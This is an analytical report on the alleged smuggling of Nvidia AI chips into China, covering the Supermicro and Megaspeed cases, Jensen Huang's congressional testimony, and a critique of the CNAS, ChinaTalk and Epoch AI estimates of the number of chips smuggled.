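The audit gives a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI's figures imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, or $250,000 for a server with eight. At that price, the 2,107 servers recorded in August 2025 would have cost around $530 million, which is close to the amount traced to China, although this may be a coincidence. Company-1 would have bought about 10,000 servers in all, so even if every server in the audit was a dummy, they would account for only about a fifth of its purchases.

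Many news outlets treated the larger figure as the amount that had reached China, or was meant to.

- Scannell of CNN reported that the three were charged with "diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers" to China.
- California Insider's *US Charges Supermicro Cofounder, 2 Workers With Sending Nvidia Chips to China* attributed to the indictment an allegation that the defendants had diverted at least $2.5 billion of servers.
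- StratNews Global attributed a similar statement to the Justice Department, that the three had helped to smuggle "at least $2.5 billion worth" of technology to China.

The Justice Department made this mistake easy. In the subheading of its press release, it accused the three of conspiring to divert "Billions of Dollars' Worth of Servers" to China. That can fairly describe what the defendants planned, and the department explains further down who bought what. But the release's only figure in the billions is the $2.5 billion, so a reporter who needed a number for the headline would naturally choose it.

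Other reports were more careful. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis of Reuters reported that more than half a billion dollars of servers had been diverted in the spring of 2025. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* used the larger figure in its headline but distinguished between the two in the text. In October, AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, described the charge as "conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion" of technology. This wording is safer than Scannell's because people can conspire to divert more than they deliver, but the article omits the $510 million figure, so most readers would assume that the whole amount had gone to China.

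### What Sun's guilty plea settles

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026. The March indictment had charged him with three conspiracies: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. AsiaOne reports that he admitted four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice.

The reports give different dates. EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of 12 November, but AsiaOne had already cited a court filing about the plea on 10 October. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, wrote that same day that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors. So Sun must have pleaded guilty in October, and the November date may belong to a later document.

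Sun's plea makes it very hard to argue that the smuggling scheme was invented. It does not prove that $2.5 billion of servers reached China, because Sun could be guilty of all four counts whether the amount was $510 million or $2.5 billion. It also does not prove that Liaw or Chang took part. Sun has agreed to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, which could strengthen their case, but Liaw's lawyers can point out that Sun has a reason to please prosecutors before he is sentenced in September 2027.

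Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and has not appeared in court. Supermicro said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Unless Liaw also makes a deal, a trial would give defence lawyers their first chance to publicly challenge the evidence about where the servers went.

### What court records add, and what they miss

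A reporter who sees a contract usually has to trust whoever provided it, but investigators can compare it with bank transfers, customs declarations and the manufacturer's serial numbers, each from a different source. If a serial number on a California invoice later turns up on a machine in China, investigators don't need a broker's word that the machine went there. Messages can show whether people knew the real destination. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants and brokers used encrypted chats to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide this from auditors.

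Investigators can also watch a crime in progress. According to Particle.news, an undercover agent in Operation Gatekeeper saw people relabelling GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors say the labels carried a made-up brand name, SANDKYAN. A customs officer looking for Nvidia products would have missed the relabelled GPUs.

The cases almost certainly cover only part of the trade. Prosecutors can charge only the people they catch, and they leave out shipments they suspect but can't prove. Many of the people involved are in China, where selling the chips is legal, or in countries that may not extradite them.

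Cases are also slow. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023, prosecutors announced charges almost two and a half years later, and Liaw's next known court date is more than a year after that. The conspiracy involving Thai companies allegedly began in May 2023 and led to charges only in 2026. Epoch AI notes that a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 came long before the public indictment, so other undisclosed investigations may be under way. A count of court cases in December 2026 is therefore a poor measure of smuggling in 2026. Researchers who use the cases to estimate a total have to guess the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has become public.

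Court records can also overstate the trade. A jury may reject an allegation, or prosecutors may include seized chips in the value of a scheme. A careful minimum includes only the chips that a plea or verdict places in China. The clearest example in the table is Hao Global's 1,776 H100s, which are equal to about 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI assigns to Supermicro.

### Did any of the chips go to a Chinese AI lab?

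The public accounts of these cases do not identify DeepSeek or any other leading Chinese AI lab as the final user of the chips. In its release on Supermicro, the Justice Department refers only to "customers in China." Prosecutors may know more, since they say they have messages that include delivery locations. In Operation Gatekeeper, court documents identify a Chinese company that tried to buy many of the chips, according to The Wire China, but the company may not have received them.

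The buyers could include cloud companies, universities and ordinary businesses. The broker William, for example, said in 2024 that he had sold 2,400 H100s to an appliance maker.

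## Comparing import records with inspections: the Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported more Nvidia chips than the defendants in any of the criminal cases allegedly handled, but prosecutors had announced no charges against it by late November 2026. Suspicion of the company comes mainly from comparing the number of chips in customs records with the number Nvidia's inspectors later found.

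A businesswoman named Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023 to rent out computing power. Nvidia approved the company within four days, and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg article in Free Malaysia Today. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes Megaspeed as the former 7Road International, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state.

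In October 2025 *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, in The New York Times, traced Megaspeed's business listings to a near-empty office in Singapore, a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur, and a Malaysian data centre and shopping mall. An empty office is weak evidence, since a cloud company keeps its computers elsewhere. Nvidia told the newspaper that a company based outside China wholly owned Megaspeed and that it had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS wrote in September 2026 that the ultimate owners may have ties to China. Both could be right, because the people who control a business can own it through a foreign holding company. Who controls Megaspeed matters legally, since a company headquartered in China needed a licence to receive restricted chips even in Singapore.

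### A gap of 50,000 chips

In December 2025 Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between its launch in 2023 and that November. That is about $34,000 per chip, a normal price for a chip and its share of a server. The figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Nvidia's staff had catalogued about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, which left about 50,000, or 37% of the imports, unexplained.

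At the same average price, those 50,000 chips would be worth about $1.7 billion, more than three times the value of the servers that prosecutors trace to China in the Supermicro case. Epoch AI therefore also has to decide how many of the 50,000 to count as smuggled when it estimates the whole trade. But Bloomberg found no clear evidence that any had gone to China illegally, according to Thairath Online. A gap like this can arise in several other ways.

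| Explanation | Lawful? | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Some chips entered both Malaysia and Indonesia, so the records count them twice | Yes | The same serial numbers in both countries' shipping papers |
| The chips were in transit, or arrived after the inspectors' visit | Yes | A later visit that finds them |
| They were in storage, waiting for a building or a power supply | Yes | A warehouse inspection, and contracts for the unfinished data centre |
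| They were running at sites the inspectors did not visit | Yes | Electricity bills, followed by a visit |
| Megaspeed resold them outside China | Usually, unless the buyer had its headquarters in China | Sales contracts, and the chips at the buyer's site |
| Someone diverted them to China | No | Shipping papers, or their serial numbers on machines in China |

Several of these could be true at once. For example, if 20,000 chips were in warehouses and another 10,000 appeared twice in the records, 20,000 of the 50,000 would remain unexplained. The gap could also be larger than 50,000, because Bloomberg's 136,000 is a minimum taken from the records of two countries, and Megaspeed also had a Thai subsidiary.

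Some of the innocent explanations become less believable with time. Chips that were in transit in November 2025 should have reached a data centre within a few months. Servers can stay in storage longer, but this is expensive because a cloud company earns nothing from them while newer chips keep coming out. A second count at the end of 2026 would therefore be much more informative than the first.

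### What Nvidia's inspections covered

Nvidia visited Megaspeed's facilities several times. In October 2025, Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that employees who had visited that week "found no evidence of diversion" and had confirmed that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud". "Small" is an odd description of a company with 86,000 chips, since xAI's Colossus cluster started up in 2024 with 100,000. Rizzo may have meant only the site the employees had just visited, or he may have been comparing Megaspeed with Nvidia's largest customers.

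By December Nvidia was saying that its inspectors had accounted for all the chips on site, according to Thairath Online. If Bloomberg's import figure is even roughly right, "all" can only mean the chips that Nvidia expected to find at the places it visited. In that case, the inspections could not support Nvidia's conclusion that nothing had been diverted, because the inspectors would have found the same 86,000 chips whether the other 50,000 were in a warehouse in Malaysia or a data centre in Shanghai.

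The inspections are evidence against the more extreme theory that Megaspeed was purely a front, as Company-1 allegedly was in the Supermicro case. Nvidia's count suggests that most of Megaspeed's chips stayed in Southeast Asia. This assumes that the inspectors looked at working machines and did not rely on labels, which people in other smuggling schemes allegedly copied or moved onto different servers. It also assumes that the chips were not moved after the inspectors left. The broker William claimed that his 300 servers went to China soon after Nvidia's staff inspected them.

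Nvidia's standard for what counts as a warning sign was also fairly relaxed. Tim Teter, its general counsel, told House investigators on 2 December 2026 that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling, according to *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). This summary by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority does not make clear whether 50 chips were really missing or the question was hypothetical. Fifty chips would be a tiny part of Megaspeed's stock, and an honest company with 86,000 could easily lose track of that many. But small shipments can matter to investigators. In the Florida case, agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s.

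The US government made its own check in June 2025, when Commerce Department agents and Singaporean police carried out an on-site inspection and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The government has not published what they found. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, so the visit evidently did not end the suspicions.

### Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre

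The first public evidence of restricted chips at a Chinese site linked to Megaspeed came on 27 November 2026. Bloomberg had found loan documents describing Blackwell hardware at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed and Alice Huang. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), the company Shanghai Shuoyao had offered the hardware as collateral for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. The documents gave the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 Blackwell chips.

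Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, says the reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database, which showed that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had built the rack. An invented serial number would probably not have matched a real one for the right kind of machine. Shuoyao could have copied the number from a rack elsewhere, but it would then have been deceiving its own bank, which could send someone to check.

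When a second company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, took out a loan in late 2025, it described a GB200 server, which is also a Blackwell product. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips. If those were already in Shanghai when it borrowed, they arrived before January 2026, when US officials began to consider licences for H200s. Blackwell chips have always needed a licence, and President Trump has said he does not want China to have them. The documents are therefore good evidence of smuggling, and they undermine Jensen Huang's old argument that such systems are too big to smuggle.

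They are much weaker evidence against Megaspeed. Stan writes that the rack's route into China is unclear, and Gigabyte declined to name its first buyer. Shuoyao called its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", which confirms that the two did business but doesn't confirm that Megaspeed supplied the rack. Investigators could settle this by comparing the serial number with Gigabyte's sales records and Megaspeed's import papers.

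The known hardware also accounts for less than 1% of the 50,000 unexplained chips. The 32 H200 servers hold eight chips each, or 256 in total, and the GB300 rack holds 72. Even if Kezhan's GB200 "server" was another full rack, the total is 400. There may well be more at the site, because one rack seems worth much less than Shuoyao's loan. Even at $50,000 per chip, about what brokers charged for H100s in 2024, a rack of 72 would be worth $3.6 million, a quarter of the loan. Either the bank valued the rack very highly or Shuoyao pledged other things too.

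### The $7.5 billion figure

A much larger number had appeared earlier in November. The Information's *How Jensen Huang's Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang Enabled $7 Billion-Plus Nvidia Chip Sales* reported that the rapport between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang facilitated the shipment of at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, which the headline called sales "to China". Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI GPU imports* reported that 240,000 banned chips, mostly H100s and H200s, were moved into China.

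The Information claims both that the chips went to China and that the relationship helped them get there, and evidence for one would not prove the other. Its reported total works out to about $31,000 per chip, close to the $34,000 in Megaspeed's import records. Black-market sellers were asking $37,500 or more in 2024, so the total may be based on what the importers paid rather than what Chinese buyers paid.

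However, Megaspeed alone could hardly have moved 240,000 chips into China, since that is 104,000 more than all the imports Bloomberg found. If the 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued stayed in place, Megaspeed could have diverted at most about 50,000, or around a fifth of The Information's total. The rest may have gone through other companies, or Megaspeed may have imported far more than the customs records show. A third possibility is that Chinese customers rented some of the chips in Southeast Asia. A writer might loosely call that a sale to China, but it would not fit Tom's Hardware's statement that the chips moved "into China".

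### Chips sent to China and chips used from China

Megaspeed had large Chinese customers, so Chinese companies may have used much of its computing power without any chips leaving Southeast Asia. Crypto News Navigator reports that Megaspeed leased capacity to the technology company Alibaba at many of its sites. This kind of renting was generally lawful until the remote access rule of November 2026.

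The best evidence of Megaspeed's scale comes from internal company documents that Reuters reviewed, in an article AsiaOne carried as *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The headline amount is in Singapore dollars and equals US$13.3 billion, so reading it as US dollars would overstate the total by a quarter. The documents cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, including equipment orders, customer deposits, data centre agreements and loans. The same machines could therefore be counted twice, once when Megaspeed ordered them and again when a customer put down a deposit. This may partly explain why the total is almost three times the US$4.6 billion of recorded imports. Megaspeed may also have signed contracts for hardware that never arrived.

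Two of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore. One is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and the other is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. Both come to about $3.45 million per system. That price is far too high for a server with eight chips but consistent with a rack of 72, at around $48,000 per chip. The 440 systems would then contain about 31,700 chips, or 80,000 H100-equivalents. If most of the 50,000 unexplained chips were H100s or H200s, this order would provide more computing power than all of them combined. Reuters does not report whether Megaspeed delivered the systems, and the 615 may include some of the 440.

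According to AsiaOne, both entries were amendments to an agreement to supply computing power, under which the customer uses chips in a data centre abroad without buying them. But the deposit seems to have been large enough to cover the full cost of the hardware. Investigators may ask whether Megaspeed was really buying the racks for Alibaba, because the United States introduced rules in 2023 to curb shipments of restricted chips acquired on behalf of Chinese companies. Alibaba says Apex never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions, but that does not establish how much computing power Apex used.

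The documents do not show any hardware reaching China. They also do not identify the final users of the computing power or establish whether Chinese companies used it remotely. If inspectors found all 136,000 chips in Malaysia and Indonesia, they could clear Megaspeed of smuggling those chips, but they would need usage logs or customer contracts to learn which companies had trained models on them.

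The Senate hearing on 3 December covered both subjects (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The chairman, Tim Scott, mentioned reports of chips "diverted to Chinese owned companies" and separate reports of Chinese developers using chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He called the situation unacceptable without distinguishing what had been illegal from what had been allowed. When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Jensen Huang replied that it was hard to know who the end users were, because "obviously they're not my customers".

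### The blacklisting

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, several related companies and Apex to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the rule's stated reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips.

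The words "or becoming" make this a much weaker statement than an indictment. The department can list a company for what it might do, without showing that it has diverted any chips or giving it a hearing first. The officials who decided may have seen secret evidence, but the rule does not identify which chips, if any, reached unauthorised users. There is also some doubt about what prompted the listing, because the department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and acted only when the company was at the centre of a scandal.

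Six days earlier, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) had published an unusual joint statement to correct what they called inaccurate information about the investigation. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the statement's timeline, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. But according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Teter said he had ordered the block on sales in October 2025.

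Either date reflects poorly on Nvidia. If it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June, it had already cut off its largest customer in Southeast Asia when it told The New York Times in October that it saw no evidence of diversion. If it stopped in October, it kept selling for about five months after investigators had asked for the records. Or Nvidia may have put Megaspeed on an internal list in June and not fully enforced the ban until October.

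Teter also said that Nvidia had been blocking sales to other companies in Alice Huang's network since November, but that it may not have told the server makers that sell its products in Southeast Asia. If so, a blocked company could still have bought servers containing Nvidia chips from those makers.

### What Jensen Huang conceded

Congress questioned Nvidia's judgement of Megaspeed because Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang. He resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports about the relationship, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. US officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of links to Chinese intelligence, which Reuters could not verify. The Chinese government called the accusations groundless and a smear, and Jensen Huang told Congress that he had not believed she was a spy. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing and says she left in August 2025.

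The relationship is a reason to doubt Nvidia's impartiality, but not evidence that chips went to China. Teter described a meeting in 2025 at which the two Huangs, two senior Nvidia executives and a Megaspeed lawyer discussed a Singaporean investigation into Alice Huang. He later asked US export officials about their investigation of Megaspeed, and they told him it would be "highly unusual" to share such information. When House investigators asked Teter whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to ask as a favour to Alice Huang, he said that one "must consider the possibility".

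Jensen Huang's position on smuggling changed in stages:

- In May 2025 he said in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.
- On 1 December 2026, in a written statement to two House committees, he said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. He also wrote that Megaspeed had not diverted chips there, "to the best of my knowledge", as quoted by Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*.
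- In the closed interview that followed, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny it. He would not say whether he stood by his remark of 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).
- On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report.

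The headlines about the House interview were stronger than the committee's account of it. Gioino (2026), in the *Fortune* article *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reported that Huang admitted some chips ended up in China. The committee wrote in its own heading that he "finally admits" diversion exists, but below it reported only that he did not deny it. Representative Meeks's version, that Huang agreed some chips had been diverted to China, is closer to *Fortune*'s. The headline of CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) gives the opinion of the committee's chairman, not something Huang conceded. This dispute is less important because Huang told the Senate, publicly and under oath, that he believed smuggling was happening.

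He told the senators that the smuggling happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers. He did not concede that Megaspeed was responsible, but said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to it, including affiliates Nvidia had learned about only from recent news reports. Nvidia had previously announced that it found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed, apparently without knowing all the companies in the group.

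His denials are also mostly about what he and Nvidia believed. The statement that Nvidia never sold to a customer it believed was diverting chips could be true even if Megaspeed had diverted all 50,000. "To the best of my knowledge" is a normal phrase in testimony, but Huang's knowledge seems to have been limited. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made or why it had stopped selling. He repeatedly said Teter was responsible for such matters.

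On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The statement did not clear Megaspeed. Gioino reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters the Commerce Department sent to Nvidia, which could help show what Nvidia knew.

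## Estimating how many chips were smuggled in total

Court cases, press reports and import records each reveal only part of the trade, so researchers estimating the total have to guess how much smuggling went undetected. The main public estimates come from a June 2025 report by CNAS, the article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, and an April 2026 study by Epoch AI. Their central figures range from 140,000 chips for 2024 alone to 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

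### Monte Carlo simulation

All three use Monte Carlo simulation, a way of calculating with uncertain numbers. Suppose between 40 and 150 vendors sell smuggled chips, and each sells between 200 and 12,000 a year. A computer picks a random number of vendors and a random sales volume from these ranges, multiplies them and records the result. It repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case) and sorts the results by size. The middle result is the median. Discarding the lowest 5% and the highest 5% leaves the 90% range.

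The simulation shows how much uncertainty in the inputs carries over into the answer, but it can't make the inputs more accurate. If China really had 500 vendors, running the simulation another million times would not reveal it. A 90% range has a 90% chance of containing the truth only if the researchers' assumptions are right.

### CNAS's estimate for 2024

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who wrote the CNAS report, modelled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies outside China buy small lots of chips from resellers, relabel them and send them to vendors in China. In the second, a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia orders chips in bulk and secretly sends some of them to China.

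For the first route, Grunewald and Fist assumed that 38 to 150 vendors each sold an average of 17 to 1,000 chips a month. They got the range of vendors by roughly halving and doubling the 70 or so distributors that The Wall Street Journal found. They found a similar number by searching Chinese websites, though many may have been the same sellers the Journal found.

A rough version of the calculation needs only a middle value for each range. Because the ranges are so wide, the sensible middle is the number that is as many times larger than the bottom as it is smaller than the top. That gives about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month, so the annual total is

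75 × 130 × 12 = 117,000 chips.

For the second route, they assumed that one to ten cloud companies each bought 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverted 40% to 99% of them, which gives a range of 4,000 to 990,000 chips. They assigned a 75% chance that only the first route was used on a large scale, a 20% chance that smugglers used both, and a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong. The resulting median was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

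The estimate depends most on how much a typical vendor sells. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, the average was about 200 chips a year. Seventy vendors selling 200 chips each would have sold 14,000, a tenth of the median estimate. CNAS used this average as the bottom of its range because reporters had also found single deals of 2,000 to 4,800 chips and vendors who regularly handled orders of several hundred. A few large sellers can sell more than dozens of small ones, so it is reasonable to assume a higher average, but that assumption accounts for most of the final number.

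The method may also overestimate smuggling, since Grunewald and Fist acknowledge that they focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an earlier report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where Grunewald works, estimated only how many chips would get through if people linked to China tried to smuggle them on a large scale. By 2025 CNAS considered it very likely that they were trying. In October 2023 Grunewald and Fist had given a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, so their median estimate rose elevenfold in less than two years.

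They were inconsistent about how sure they were. In one passage they wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips, but in others they called this more likely than not. Only the weaker wording fits a range that starts at 10,000.

### ChinaTalk's extension to 2025

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk used CNAS's estimate of 140,000 for 2024 and ran a similar simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria expected more smuggling in 2025 because the new Blackwell chips were about two and a half times as fast as an H100, and because Chinese companies lost their legal supply of H20s in April. The article must date from April 2026, not April 2025 as Epoch AI lists it, because Zakaria used the Supermicro charges of March 2026.

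Before the news of those charges, Zakaria's median for 2025 was 240,000. Zakaria raised the lower limit for smuggling in response, and the median rose by 30%. Zakaria presents this as a sign of how easily one new report can change the estimate.

ChinaTalk reached its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents by adding 312,000 to the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024. This treats every chip in the CNAS estimate as an H100, but Epoch AI calculates that about a third were slower A100s and that the 2024 total was about 103,000 H100-equivalents. Using that figure would reduce ChinaTalk's total to about 415,000.

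ChinaTalk also used simple addition to get the range for the total, 193,500 to 1,345,000, summing the low ends for the two years and then the high ends. This range is too wide unless the errors for both years always go in the same direction. If smuggling was near the bottom of the range in 2024, it could still have been in the middle in 2025.

### Epoch AI's two-sided model

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legitimate supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimates the same total at each of these two points. It counts only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese customers rented abroad.

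Epoch AI estimates diversion by adding up alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. It reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then increases it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The median estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China by their sales, as CNAS did. It uses CNAS's 38 to 150 vendors for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, because fewer articles included vendor counts that year. It also uses CNAS's sales volumes, but lets the largest sellers reach a rate of 40,000 chips a year during the months after the H20 ban, when the Financial Times reported one reseller's sales of almost $400 million. Because some Chinese companies probably arrange their own smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle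 about 82% of the chips and scales the result up to cover the rest. The median is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates into a median of 660,000 and a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is higher than a weighted average of the two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, because Epoch AI averages individual simulation results instead. A weighted average of the medians would fall below their midpoint of 615,000, since Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion estimate, which is the lower of the two.

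For example, suppose two models each produce 400,000, 600,000 or 1.1 million with equal probability, so each has a median of 600,000. Pairing every result of one model with every result of the other gives nine equally likely averages. In thousands, they are 400, 500, 500, 600, 750, 750, 850, 850 and 1,100. Their median is 750,000, because one very high result pulls up the average. The extremes also become rarer, since the average is 400,000 only when both models produce 400,000.

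This is why Epoch AI's combined range starts at 290,000, higher than the low end of either model. A narrower range makes sense if the two models' errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out. But if both models are too high for the same reason, averaging them doesn't reduce that error, and the range should stay about as wide as before. Epoch AI corrected for a similar problem within the resale model, where adding independent results for three periods of 2025 made the total for the year look too certain. It doesn't describe a correction like this for the two main estimates.

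The table gives the estimates by year. The conversions between chips and H100-equivalents are Epoch AI's, except for ChinaTalk's own totals.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk together | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
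| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates differ more in total computing power than in the number of chips. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes. Epoch AI bases its assumption on the Supermicro charges, the Megaspeed reports and the Financial Times' description of the B200 as widely available.

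Epoch AI also breaks its totals down by quarter, but the 2024 breakdown adds no evidence about when smuggling grew. Epoch divides the annual total in proportion to Nvidia's H100 production one quarter earlier, so the quarterly estimates rise because Nvidia's production rose.

### Working through the diversion estimate by hand

The alleged cases on Epoch AI's list add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 80% of this is accurate, which leaves 225,600 H100-equivalents. Dividing that by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that is publicly known, gives the estimated total. If the rate is a quarter, the total is four times the known amount.

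| Detection rate | Calculation | Total in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225,600 ÷ 0.10 | 2,256,000 |
| 25% | 225,600 ÷ 0.25 | 902,400 |
| 80% | 225,600 ÷ 0.80 | 282,000 |

At a detection rate of 80%, the two adjustments cancel out and the total is still 282,000. Varying the detection rate alone changes the total by a factor of eight.

Epoch AI's central detection rate of about 25% gives about 900,000 here, far more than its published median of 530,000. The published median is lower because Epoch AI also assumes that some chips in individual cases may not have reached China. For Supermicro, it assumes that between 70,000 and 141,000 H100-equivalents reached China. For Megaspeed, it assumes that between none and all of the 50,000 unexplained chips did, which is up to 111,000 H100-equivalents.

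Using the midpoints of both ranges reduces the alleged total from 282,000 to about 191,000. The estimate is then 191,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000, which is most of the way down to 530,000. Doubts about smaller cases, such as the Singapore fraud case, probably explain much of the remaining difference.

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 of the alleged total of 282,000, or about nine tenths. The other ten cases have little effect on the total. Even if all three big broker deals of 2024 were invented, it would fall by only 3%.

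Each H100-equivalent on the list adds 0.8 ÷ 0.25, or 3.2, to the simplified total, so removing Megaspeed would lower the total by about 355,000, to roughly 550,000. That is a large part of the estimate to base on a gap between import records and an inspection. The evidence for Supermicro is stronger because it includes an indictment and a guilty plea, but the servers that prosecutors explicitly trace to China amount to only about 29,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of the lowest amount Epoch AI allows for.

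### The detection rate

Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion (25% detected, by its account) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these closer comparisons than the drug trade because chip smugglers also lie on financial and business documents. It also argues that discovering a shipment is easier than stopping it. Investigators who catch a regular smuggler can use old invoices to find shipments from years before, as the Supermicro case shows.

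The comparison with tax evasion is still weak. Tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they normally miss by thoroughly auditing a random sample of taxpayers. Nobody has done this for server shipments to Southeast Asia, so there is no data on whether the detection rate for chips is nearer 10% or 60%.

Epoch AI also gives two different 90% ranges for the detection rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The simulation probably used the range in the note, because the median given there is 24.5%, which is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%. The geometric mean of 10% and 80% would be 28%. The inconsistency mainly affects the low end of the estimate. The simplified total is 376,000 chips at a detection rate of 60% and 282,000 at 80%.

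Dividing by a single detection rate also assumes that undiscovered smuggling resembles what investigators and reporters have found. In the simplified version, a 25% rate implies about 677,000 undiscovered H100-equivalents, equal to nearly five more schemes the size of Supermicro's at its full alleged value. Such schemes need large warehouses, many accomplices and billions of dollars in orders, so they are probably easier to discover than a courier with six chips. If investigators have already found most of the large schemes, the detection rate measured by computing power could be well above 25%, even if most smugglers are never caught.

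But the estimate may be too low, because smuggling cases can take years to become public. When Epoch AI published it, investigators had had only a few months to uncover shipments from late 2025, which were more likely than earlier ones to contain fast Blackwell chips.

Newly discovered cases are also hard to add to the estimate. In the simplified calculation, adding a case worth 10,000 H100-equivalents raises the total by 32,000. But if smugglers moved those chips unnoticed in 2024, the estimate already included them as undiscovered chips. Finding them should then also raise the detection rate, and the total need not change. Anyone who adds cases without reconsidering the detection rate will tend to produce a higher estimate each time.

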